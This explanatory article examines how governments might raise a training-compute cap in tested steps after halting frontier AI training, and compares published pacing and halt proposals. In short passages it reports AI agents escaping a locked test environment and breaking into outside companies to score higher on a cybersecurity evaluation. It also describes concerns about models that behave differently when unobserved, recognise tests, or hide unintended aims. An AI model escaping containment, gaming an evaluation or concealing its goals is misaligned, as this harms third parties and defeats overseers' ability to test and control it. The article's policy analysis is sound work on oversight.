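# Raising AI training compute in tested steps after a halt on frontier training

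## What is a stepwise increase in permitted training compute?

A stepwise increase in permitted training compute is a way to gradually end a halt on the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments that had stopped developers from training models above a certain size would raise the limit in small steps. The limit would apply to the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Each increase would allow somewhat larger training runs, testers would examine the resulting models, and the next increase would require formal approval. Doctors raise the dose of a new drug in early trials in a similar way, and engineers bring a new reactor up to full power through a series of tested levels.

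### How developers train a model and count the work

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start of training their values are close to random. The developer's software feeds the network text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software then compares this prediction with the token that does come next, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens and call the stage pretraining. A second stage, reinforcement learning, follows: the model attempts tasks, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving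 science problems and writing code among the things that models learn there. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total amount of work done, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from a law and technology journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's rating equivalent to the car's speed.

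For pretraining, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. The network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and tracing the error back through the network takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on about 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25, or roughly 10^25 FLOP.

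For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. It leaves out reinforcement learning and any computation used to generate artificial training text. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes: most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the European Union's AI Act counts everything that goes into improving the model before its release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data. A legal limit needs the wider count, because otherwise a developer could stop pretraining just under the limit and continue the second stage of training for as long as it liked.

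### Why compute matters, and what it leaves open

Developers have spent more and more on training because it has produced better models. Researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that relate compute to a model's loss, the size of its prediction errors on unseen text. As developers increase parameters, text and compute together, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. A model that predicts text better has usually learned more about the text's subject matter, so it also tends to do better at translation, programming or chemistry questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

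The link between compute and particular abilities is much looser. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers argue that such jumps result from the scoring, because all-or-nothing marks hide gradual improvement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports both views and replies that all-or-nothing marks are often the ones that matter, because a sum is either right or wrong. Regulators face similar yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and they cannot answer them from a loss curve. Better algorithms loosen the link further by steadily reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

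For this reason, a scheme that counts compute also needs capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a fully or partly trained model can do. Older evaluations resemble school exams. One widely used benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Newer ones give the model tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in real software, and record how far it gets. Such a test gives a lower bound on the model's ability, since a more skilful tester might have got better results from it.

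The tests themselves can also be dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. The company's AI agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Anyone who plans to test a stronger model before approving it has to account for harm during the test.

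### The parts of the scheme

Six terms describe how stepwise increases work. A halt is a binding stop to training above a stated compute limit. The cap is the highest training compute permitted at a given time, and a step is one increase in the cap. A gate is the set of tests and the approval required before the next step. Dwell time is the minimum period a cap stays unchanged. The fallback rule specifies what must happen when a model fails a gate.

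A hypothetical example, with invented dates and thresholds, shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a group of governments has agreed to halt training above 10^26 FLOP and set up a common authority to run the halt. Developers may still train, study and sell models below that line. The authority has set a dwell time of twelve months and published in advance which test results would count as a failure.

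During those twelve months the authority's evaluators test the strongest models that developers have trained under the cap. They have the models attack simulated company networks, measure how much the models help a novice with a dangerous pathogen, and look for signs that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that no one is watching. One developer applies to train a larger system and files a safety case with its application. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe in a stated use.

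In month thirteen the authority allows only this developer to make a supervised pilot run at 10^27 FLOP. If the developer keeps the ratio of text to parameters from the worked example, then by the approximation a run at 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 320 billion parameters on 54 trillion tokens, and a run at 10^27 trains one with a trillion parameters on 170 trillion tokens. On 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the smaller run takes 29 days and the larger one about 290. Inspectors therefore have most of a year to watch the pilot run, and the authority can require tests partway through, say at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, when most of the compute has yet to be used.

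If the model passes both the halfway and final tests, the authority approves the step, raising the cap to 10^27 FLOP for everybody. A new dwell time then begins, and the procedure repeats with 10^28 FLOP as the next level. Including three months for the final tests, the cycle takes a little over two years. Without a halt, developers would increase training compute tenfold in about seventeen months at the growth rate Epoch AI gives.

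Suppose that during the halfway tests the model breaks into a network that the authority had put off limits to any approved system. The fallback rule takes effect automatically. The developer stops the run and locks away every copy of the model's weights (the file that holds its parameters), and the cap stays at 10^26 FLOP. The authority accepts no new application until the developer explains the result and shows that it has dealt with the cause. If the danger had been found only after the step, when several companies already had models trained with 10^27 FLOP, the rule would have had to be harsher, perhaps lowering the cap again and requiring those companies to withdraw models already in use.

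The cap rises only when both the dwell time and the gate are satisfied, so an excellent test result in month three does not shorten the wait, and twelve months without incident are not enough if the tests have not been passed. Almost everything else in the example is open to dispute, including the tenfold step, the unit of measurement and the choice to let a single developer go first.

### The position in December 2026

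No halt of this kind is in force anywhere. Laws that mention training compute use it as a threshold at which duties begin, such as reporting to the government or testing for dangerous abilities. A developer that performs those duties may train as large a model as it can afford. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first example, and President Trump revoked it. The EU's AI Act also contains a threshold. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill built around such a figure. Anthropic backed a later one, SB 53, and at the time described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold ten times lower, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues in the report that the higher figure alone would miss some capable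 models.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not change this. President Trump and six AI companies signed it, and its main commitments are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments are voluntary and create no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

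Two months before the accord, employees of frontier AI companies had asked for something closer to a brake in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. The letter had 1,171 signatures at an early count and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

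The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that proves necessary, not for a halt, and their statement gives no figure for compute. Some of them oppose a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large and safe development is possible. He does want legislated speed limits. Other readers of the letter go further than he does. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that has published a plan for an international slowdown, gives as its first option a mandatory pause on improving frontier models until there are measures under which training can resume. The group believes the US government could require some form of pacing today with almost no preparation.

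Some companies have meanwhile held back voluntarily. OpenAI paused its model training after the July break-ins. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also promised an experimental wait of fourteen days between training a frontier model and using it for research on more capable successors. This wait works like a very short dwell time, but Anthropic set it for itself and can drop it, and competitors don't have to observe it.

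The size of today's training runs is partly guesswork because companies usually keep the figures secret. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Larger runs may exist or be close. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the run that Anthropic has delayed. By contrast, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a 4 December disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set performance records.

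These figures affect which compute cap a halt could sensibly start with. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be below the compute used to train Grok 4, so part of the first step in the imaginary cycle would only return to a level one developer has already reached. Under the same cap, Anthropic could keep training models like those that led the field earlier in the year.

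## Which plans would raise the limit in steps?

Several published plans contain parts of this cycle, but none contains all of it. Two short proposals from online forums would raise a compute limit on a schedule. ControlAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, have written longer plans to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Both plans start with fixed limits and leave later changes to a board or an international body. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China raise a limit together, but the limit applies to what models can do, not to the compute that goes into them.

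### Limits that rise by the calendar

The forum post *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* comes closest to the imaginary cycle. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The post proposes one timetable for all companies that train frontier models. Each company first files a plan with the regulator, describing how it expects its model to behave and what would make it halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, measured in FLOP or parameters, and companies may begin their registered runs. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and takes later ones in order of submission.

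The regulator's staff then have six months to test the models. Some tests may be secret, and rival companies get limited access to the models to try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour. On 31 December the regulator approves models for commercial use if they behaved as their developers predicted and gave no evidence of deception or other unsafe conduct. After that, the regulator has almost no say in how customers use them.

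Every company that meets the June deadline gets an answer on the same day, so finishing a run in one month instead of six doesn't get a company to market any sooner. The deadline also limits how large a step can be in practice. To complete 10^27 FLOP in the 181 days from 1 January to 30 June, a company would need about 160,000 of the chips in the earlier example, running the whole time. A company with fewer chips would have to submit late and wait its turn.

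If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next size until some do. Taken literally, this condition is weak, because five companies could fail for having models that deceived the testers, and a sixth company's success would still open the next size to all six. The example in the previous section has a similar weakness, because one developer's pilot run determines whether the limit rises for everyone.

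The plan also ends oversight of a model size once it is two or three generations behind the newest, so anyone may then train models of that size without asking permission. The author offers this as protection against a hostile regulator, which could then delay a company but not shut it out permanently. However, models of the released sizes become more dangerous as algorithms improve, and the author concedes that the plan does not deal with risks from models far below the frontier.

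The plan doesn't settle how soon after approving models of one size the regulator would open the next. Its author wants nobody to train at the next size until researchers have studied the last one and built tests from it, and gives them a year with the approved models to do this. If the next size opened the day after approval, new runs would start before the researchers had learned anything. If the regulator waited for their year to end, each size would take two years.

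Companies in this scheme train first and ask for approval afterwards. The approval requirement protects customers and controls the next size, but several untested models of the new size exist before anyone outside the companies has examined them. The author admits that the plan does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training, but says that variants could. One reader of the post objected that a company could make a sudden algorithmic advance below the limit and use the result internally without submitting anything. The author told another commenter that regulators can probably count compute and run fixed tests, but might not recognise a new algorithm that needed evaluation. The first reader also expected the regulator to turn the schedule into an unlimited pause near superintelligence, since by then every model would be at least somewhat dangerous.

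A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, would raise two limits slightly every day on a published schedule, rather than once a year, so that the end of a pause does not bring a sudden jump in what models can do. Government or international inspectors must watch any run above the lower limit, the Frontier threshold, while it is in progress. Nobody may train above the higher limit, the Horizon threshold, without special permission, which requires a supermajority of an expert board and the agreement of every country in the scheme.

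When researchers find a way to train equally good models with less compute, a neutral international board of experts can also vote to lower the limits, using a fast but formal procedure. If a discovery cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds, for instance, the board could cut both limits by two-thirds.

The counting rules are unusually strict. A developer must add up the computation in a model's history back to September 2021, including the training of any base model and of any model that may have written some of the training text. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to improve a base model that took 10^26 to train, and includes text from another model that took 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.6 × 10^26, sixteen times what the company used for the new work. A model built only from random starting values and data that provably existed before September 2021 needs no further accounting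 for its inputs. The proposal also weights operations by precision, so a multiplication in an 8-bit format counts as one standard FLOP and a 16-bit one as 1.2, though the author regards these coefficients as negotiable.

Inspectors use a fixed share of the run's compute budget to test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training. They may pause the run if the precautions look too weak for the abilities they find, and the developer can appeal. These tests make the proposal stronger than *Rolling Thresholds* during training, but it is weaker between levels because its schedule raises the limit without waiting for test results.

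The size of that weakness depends on the daily rate, which the proposal does not specify. A rise of 0.32 per cent a day would multiply the limit by ten in two years, about the pace of the earlier example. If a developer started a 290-day run at the limit and inspectors took another three months over the final tests, the limit would have risen more than threefold before their findings were complete. Other companies could already be training at the higher level. A slower schedule would shrink this gap. Freezing the limit during tests would too, but a freeze would bring back the steps the author wanted to avoid.

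### Halts whose limits a board could change

ControlAI's A Narrow Path (October 2024) sets out a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up national institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those controls. In Phase 2, researchers develop ways to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The phases are stages of policy rather than levels of compute, so moving from Phase 0 to Phase 1 does not mean raising the permitted training compute tenfold.

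David Wood (2024), on the blog dw2, lists the headings of Phase 0. They include bans on AIs that can break out of their environment and on AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed, a rule that developers may deploy only systems with a valid safety justification, and three kinds of licence. Wood would start with restrictions like these, then tighten them into a pause on all new AI if the science of intelligence went badly, or allow a single global body to build superintelligence if it went well. Any loosening would therefore depend on scientific progress, but Wood gives no test for that progress.

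*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's policy brief for the United States, proposes compute thresholds for licensing. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present detailed plans for managing the risks, including a way to shut the system down. A data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed, a data centre would need more than three years of continuous work to reach the training threshold. Each use of a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval if the new use closely resembles an old one and adds no significant capability.

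Developers need a licence above 10^25 FLOP, but with one they may use as much compute as the regulator allows, so one company might get permission for 10^26 FLOP and another for 10^27 in the same month. The brief does ban some abilities and behaviours outright, even below the compute threshold. An AI may not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment or develop other AI systems.

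An AI Security Board of experts would define the licensing thresholds and could change the numbers. It could also order the shutdown of dangerous models. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, contains the same scheme with the same figures but calls the body an AI Safety Board. The board could raise the training threshold in steps, but neither document specifies when it should do so, by how much, or what evidence it should require first.

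Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director and the lead author of A Narrow Path, helped draft a treaty in 2023 that is closer to a true cap. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, countries would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. They would also prepare and test emergency response plans, and negotiate to create an international agency to enforce the ban. The thresholds in the draft are 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. A companion policy paper suggested exempting a multinational consortium from the cap, but the treaty text has no such exemption. One reader approved of the omission, reasoning that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it doesn't matter who builds it.

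MIRI's researchers drafted a fuller agreement in 2025, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its current limits, listed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP are monitored. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that developers must declare these runs and get approval in advance, and that the governing body may pause them.

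The separate limit on post-training matters because companies already own models trained with far more compute than the cap allows. Without it, a developer could keep improving a model it had trained with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement, as long as each round of new work stayed under 10^24 FLOP.

The agreement covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s, the AI chip that MIRI uses as its standard. At the working speed in the earlier example, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. A developer could therefore stay just below the size that draws inspectors' attention and still carry out a run that needed approval, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

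The drafters accept that the 10^24 FLOP limit is a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. Better algorithms would undermine that assumption, so the agreement also restricts research that could produce them. MIRI says little about how the limits may change, only that the thresholds "can be modified as needed" and that the agreement leaves room for exceptions for such things as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

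Under this rule, the governing body could lower the thresholds after an algorithmic discovery, or raise the strict threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and keep the zone of monitoring and advance approval beneath it. The draft therefore already contains much of what a stepwise scheme needs, including a body that approves individual runs and can pause them. It lacks a rule for deciding when training at one level has gone well enough to permit the next.

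Some readers complain that this leaves the agreement without an exit plan. A defender of the draft answers that the governing body can judge when to raise the limit once developers start to produce credible safety cases, and that anything more specific written today would be pretence. This is partly right, since tests designed in 2026 may be useless for the models of 2035. But negotiators could settle some rules now without predicting future models, such as the majority needed to raise a limit and the minimum time between increases. Those rules would constrain the governing body when pressure to raise the limit was strongest.

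### Limits on what models can do

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out four principles behind the plan: slowing AI research that AIs would otherwise automate, making the research transparent, letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels, and keeping the progress reversible if the deal collapses.

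Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but is not a listed author, describes its first steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones. They move these into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Training stops while they do this. *AI 2040 transparency plan* puts the period without large-scale AI research at about six months, in 2029.

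Training then resumes under "total research transparency", in which frontier companies publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, while data centres that serve customers stay private. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three alternatives. The first lets companies redact part of what they publish, and the second keeps algorithms secret behind very strong security. Both allow new training runs, but full publication gives outsiders the best basis for judging a safety case. The third, which the paper likens to MIRI's proposal, bans compute-intensive research, so there would be no new training and no new safety cases to judge.

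From the early 2030s, existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train stronger models in the monitored data centres. Alexander describes "a moving capabilities ceiling" that both countries raise at the same time and rate. This is where the plan comes closest to stepwise increases, but the ceiling limits capability rather than compute, so two companies with equally capable models could use very different amounts of compute.

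The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at a level that Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce a podcast interview about the plan, call "top-expert-dominating AI". Systems at this level match the best human experts but are cheaper and faster. The planners chose it because they think guards and monitoring software could contain such models inside secured data centres, even if the models had bad intentions, but could not contain a superintelligence. The models then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. If they do not solve it, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

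The scenario also includes tradable compute allowances, which are separate from the ceiling. According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries use them to keep economic growth to one doubling a year. The allowances control how fast AI transforms the economy and don't cap the compute in any one training run.

The least developed part of the plan is how the two governments decide that the ceiling may rise. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on an episode that the scenario sets in 2031. A Chinese company finds promising signs of a method that would let a model keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the method is acceptable, but American regulators want a ban, because safety cases depend on studying a model before release and such a model could acquire new abilities afterwards. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees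 to a ban that binds both countries. More generally, a practice is outlawed in the scenario when it is considered unsafe "by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

The critic objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to let a rival gain the power to cripple their economy without knowing how the two could settle disagreements before that power was used. The critic also suspects that the plan lacks a tie-breaking rule for a reason, since any rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. In this author's view, even case-by-case bargaining would improve on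 the present, because each side could see what the other was doing.

The reply is a reasonable defence of having a deal at all, but a weaker defence of the moving ceiling. In the 2031 episode, the governments have to agree in order to forbid something. Under a stepwise scheme, they would have to agree in order to raise the ceiling, so a deadlock would leave everyone at a level they have already tested. The plan could adopt that default without first settling who gets the casting vote.

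The plan does have a rule for what happens if the whole deal collapses. Each country places new data centres where its rival could seize or disable them, so that if the agreement ended, the computing power built under it would be destroyed. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, acknowledges Tom Davidson's criticism that the added chips are "dry tinder". He argues that the plan builds up a great deal of compute and keeps it away from research on stronger AI, but risks its sudden use for that research if regulation breaks down. This compute overhang grows for as long as the ceiling stays fixed and construction continues.

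In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Such limits could work much like a series of steps if regulators set a maximum capability gain from one model to the next. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

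### The rules side by side

The table uses the terms of the earlier example. A dash means that the plan has no specific rule on the point.

| Plan | Unit | Step | Gate | Dwell time | Failure rule | Who trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | FLOP or parameters | New maximum each cycle, size left open | Six months of tests; some models of the current size must pass | One cycle, length left open | Regulator postpones the next size | All companies with registered plans, at the same time |
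| Alignment Forum proposal | Weighted FLOP, including earlier models | Small daily rise; cuts after efficiency discoveries | None for the rise; inspectors test each large run | None | Inspectors pause the run; developer may appeal | Any developer below the Horizon threshold |
| A Narrow Path, with ControlAI's licensing figures | FLOP, plus banned capabilities | Board may redefine thresholds | Licence for each model above 10^25 FLOP | 20 years for the ban on superintelligence | Board may order a shutdown | Licensed companies |
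| MIRI's draft agreement | FLOP | Governing body modifies limits "as needed" | Advance approval of runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | — | Governing body may pause a monitored run | Approved developers, below 10^24 FLOP |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Capability | Both countries raise the ceiling together | Safety cases and bargaining between governments | Open-ended at top-expert level | Countries ban unsafe practices; compute destroyed if the deal ends | Several companies in several countries |
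| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capability | Government may limit the rate | Government evaluations | — | Government may block dangerous models | US companies, with evaluators on site |

The plans that move the limit most predictably contain the least detail about international enforcement. *Rolling Thresholds* relies mainly on companies' need for the American market, since a company would be unlikely to pay for an expensive training run if it could not sell the result there. MIRI and the AI Futures Project have done far more work on finding chips and inspecting data centres, but they leave the decision to raise the limit to later negotiations. Their inspection systems could also support a fixed calendar or a formal gate, so a government could combine parts of different plans.

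The plans have few rules for what happens after a bad result. Most let an authority stop the run or the model in question. Only *Rolling Thresholds* lets a bad result affect the next increase in the limit, and even there one company's success can cancel out the other companies' failures. Coordinated Pausing, a separate scheme, goes further by having developers stop together after one model fails a test, but it does not provide for raising a limit.

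The plans also start from very different limits. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so governments that adopted the cap and then raised it in tenfold steps would need three steps to pass a level that one company had reached before the halt. At a little over two years a step, as in the earlier example, that would take more than six years. Even the steps below that level could bring surprises if algorithms had improved during the halt.

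## Why raise the limit in steps at all?

Instead of raising the limit in steps, a government could lift a halt all at once or keep it indefinitely. Supporters of steps think both would be worse. They argue that researchers need models near the frontier to learn how to make the next ones safe, and that they can learn something about each level from tests at the level below. They also argue that lifting the cap all at once would let developers suddenly use years of accumulated chips and algorithms. Finally, they argue that international agreements weaken over time, so governments should use a halt while it lasts. All of these premises are open to challenge, and the one about tests has the least evidence.

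### What each level can teach

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views here, would like safety standards that apply afresh at every new level, with a realistic way of meeting them. He warns against picturing a halt as one long pause in which researchers solve alignment for good. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so he expects AI systems to do much of the work, and stronger systems could do more of it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a year of safety research is worth more close to the dangerous level, because researchers then have better models to study and a clearer idea of what a dangerous one looks like.

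During a halt, researchers would still have the strongest models built before it, and nobody understands those models well. Research could therefore be productive in the first years without raising the cap. The argument for raising it gets stronger only as researchers have less left to learn from the old models.

It is harder to establish that test results carry over from one level to the next. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents offer some support. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the escape combined abilities that testers had already seen separately, so a careful study of earlier models could have given some warning. But in that interview Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, also describes a kind of failure that no such study would catch, in which a capable model might realise it has aims its developers never intended and hide them until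 it no longer needed to.

Bad test results are a better guide to how larger models will behave than good results are. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP attacks a network it was told to leave alone, testers have strong reason to expect harmful behaviour from a model trained with 10^27. If the smaller model behaves well, they can't easily tell whether it is safe, too weak to do harm, or able to recognise a test.

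### What a halt stores up

AI Impacts argues that a cap on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if the cap suddenly disappears or developers find a way round it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been. Nobody knows how fully they could catch up. A company that had trained at 10^27 FLOP a year earlier would make better use of 10^28 than one jumping straight from 10^26. Building at a new scale also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product, though chips already running in data centres would shorten that wait considerably.

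There is little historical evidence of such bursts. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by a rapid return to the old trend. The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, though they never quite regained the earlier trend. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* says the US navy may have followed a similar pattern between the wars, but the other great powers' navies did not.

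AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom remove a ban completely, investors and skilled staff move elsewhere, and a banned industry stops buying inputs that would otherwise have kept improving. The last reason is weak for AI. In the one near-example of catch-up, land speed records, jet engines kept improving while no records were being broken, because air forces and airlines wanted them. AI resembles this case in the most important respect, because AI chips would also have a second market. A cap on training leaves companies free to buy chips for serving customers. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* also indicates that frontier companies account for less than half of all AI compute.

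A large store of unused algorithms builds up only if the halt also forbids developers to apply new methods. If developers may use them in any run below the cap, the permitted models improve year by year, and few gains are left to release when the halt ends.

### How long a halt might hold

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander argues that the main reason not to go too slowly is that the agreement might collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but the two countries let the last one expire in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, has been in force since 1970 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out. (The draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer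 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.) Even so, four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it.

Domestic bans tend to last longer than anyone planned, because the coalition that won the ban is still there when the ban comes up for renewal. AI Impacts gives the example of recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. American scientists suspended the experiments in 1974, replaced the suspension a year later with strict guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference, and afterwards relaxed some of these. That sequence looks much like a halt ending in steps, though the rules remain tighter than they were before 1974.

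A halt can also weaken even if every signatory obeys it. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Plan A estimates that about 1.5 per cent of chips would stay hidden, which gives four years by the same arithmetic. It also estimates that a secret project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. That would require going far beyond the frozen frontier, which is harder than matching it. A small group with few chips for experiments would also find new algorithms more slowly than the whole industry has.

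Raising the limit in steps makes it harder for the secret project to catch up with lawful developers. A cap that rises tenfold every two years grows about 3.2-fold a year. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, the secret project gains only 2.8-fold a year from them, and lawful developers can use better algorithms too.

### Three paths in numbers

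Suppose that when a halt begins, the cap equals the most compute that the best-equipped developer could use in one run. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. If that rate continued for five years, which is a generous assumption, developers could train with 4^5, or 1,024, times the original amount. The steps here raise the cap tenfold every two years.

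| Path | Cap in year 5 (start = 1) | Possible jump if the cap vanishes in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for five years, then immediate release | 1, then none | 1,024-fold, as planned |
| Tenfold step every two years | 100 | 10-fold |
| Indefinite halt, chip production continues | 1 | 1,024-fold |
| Indefinite halt, no growth in chips | 1 | None |

An agreement with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 41 per cent chance of collapsing within five years. If the limit rose in steps, the worst time for a collapse would be just before the second increase, when developers could make a 26-fold jump in training compute.

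Immediate release does badly because it makes the largest jump certain. Whether steps do better than an indefinite halt depends on whether the stock of chips keeps growing. If governments stopped that growth, an indefinite halt would have no compute overhang. Steps also carry a risk that the table leaves out. By year five, developers have deliberately trained models with a hundred times the original compute, and if those models are dangerous, having only a small gap left does little to help.

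### Chips as "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson's criticism of Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, concerns the total stock of chips rather than the gap below a cap. He says the plan holds software back from about 2030 while compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Plan A's own estimate, ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would go 25 times faster (5 × 5), and what would have taken a year without the extra compute would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, after four tenfold increases, the explosion would go about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

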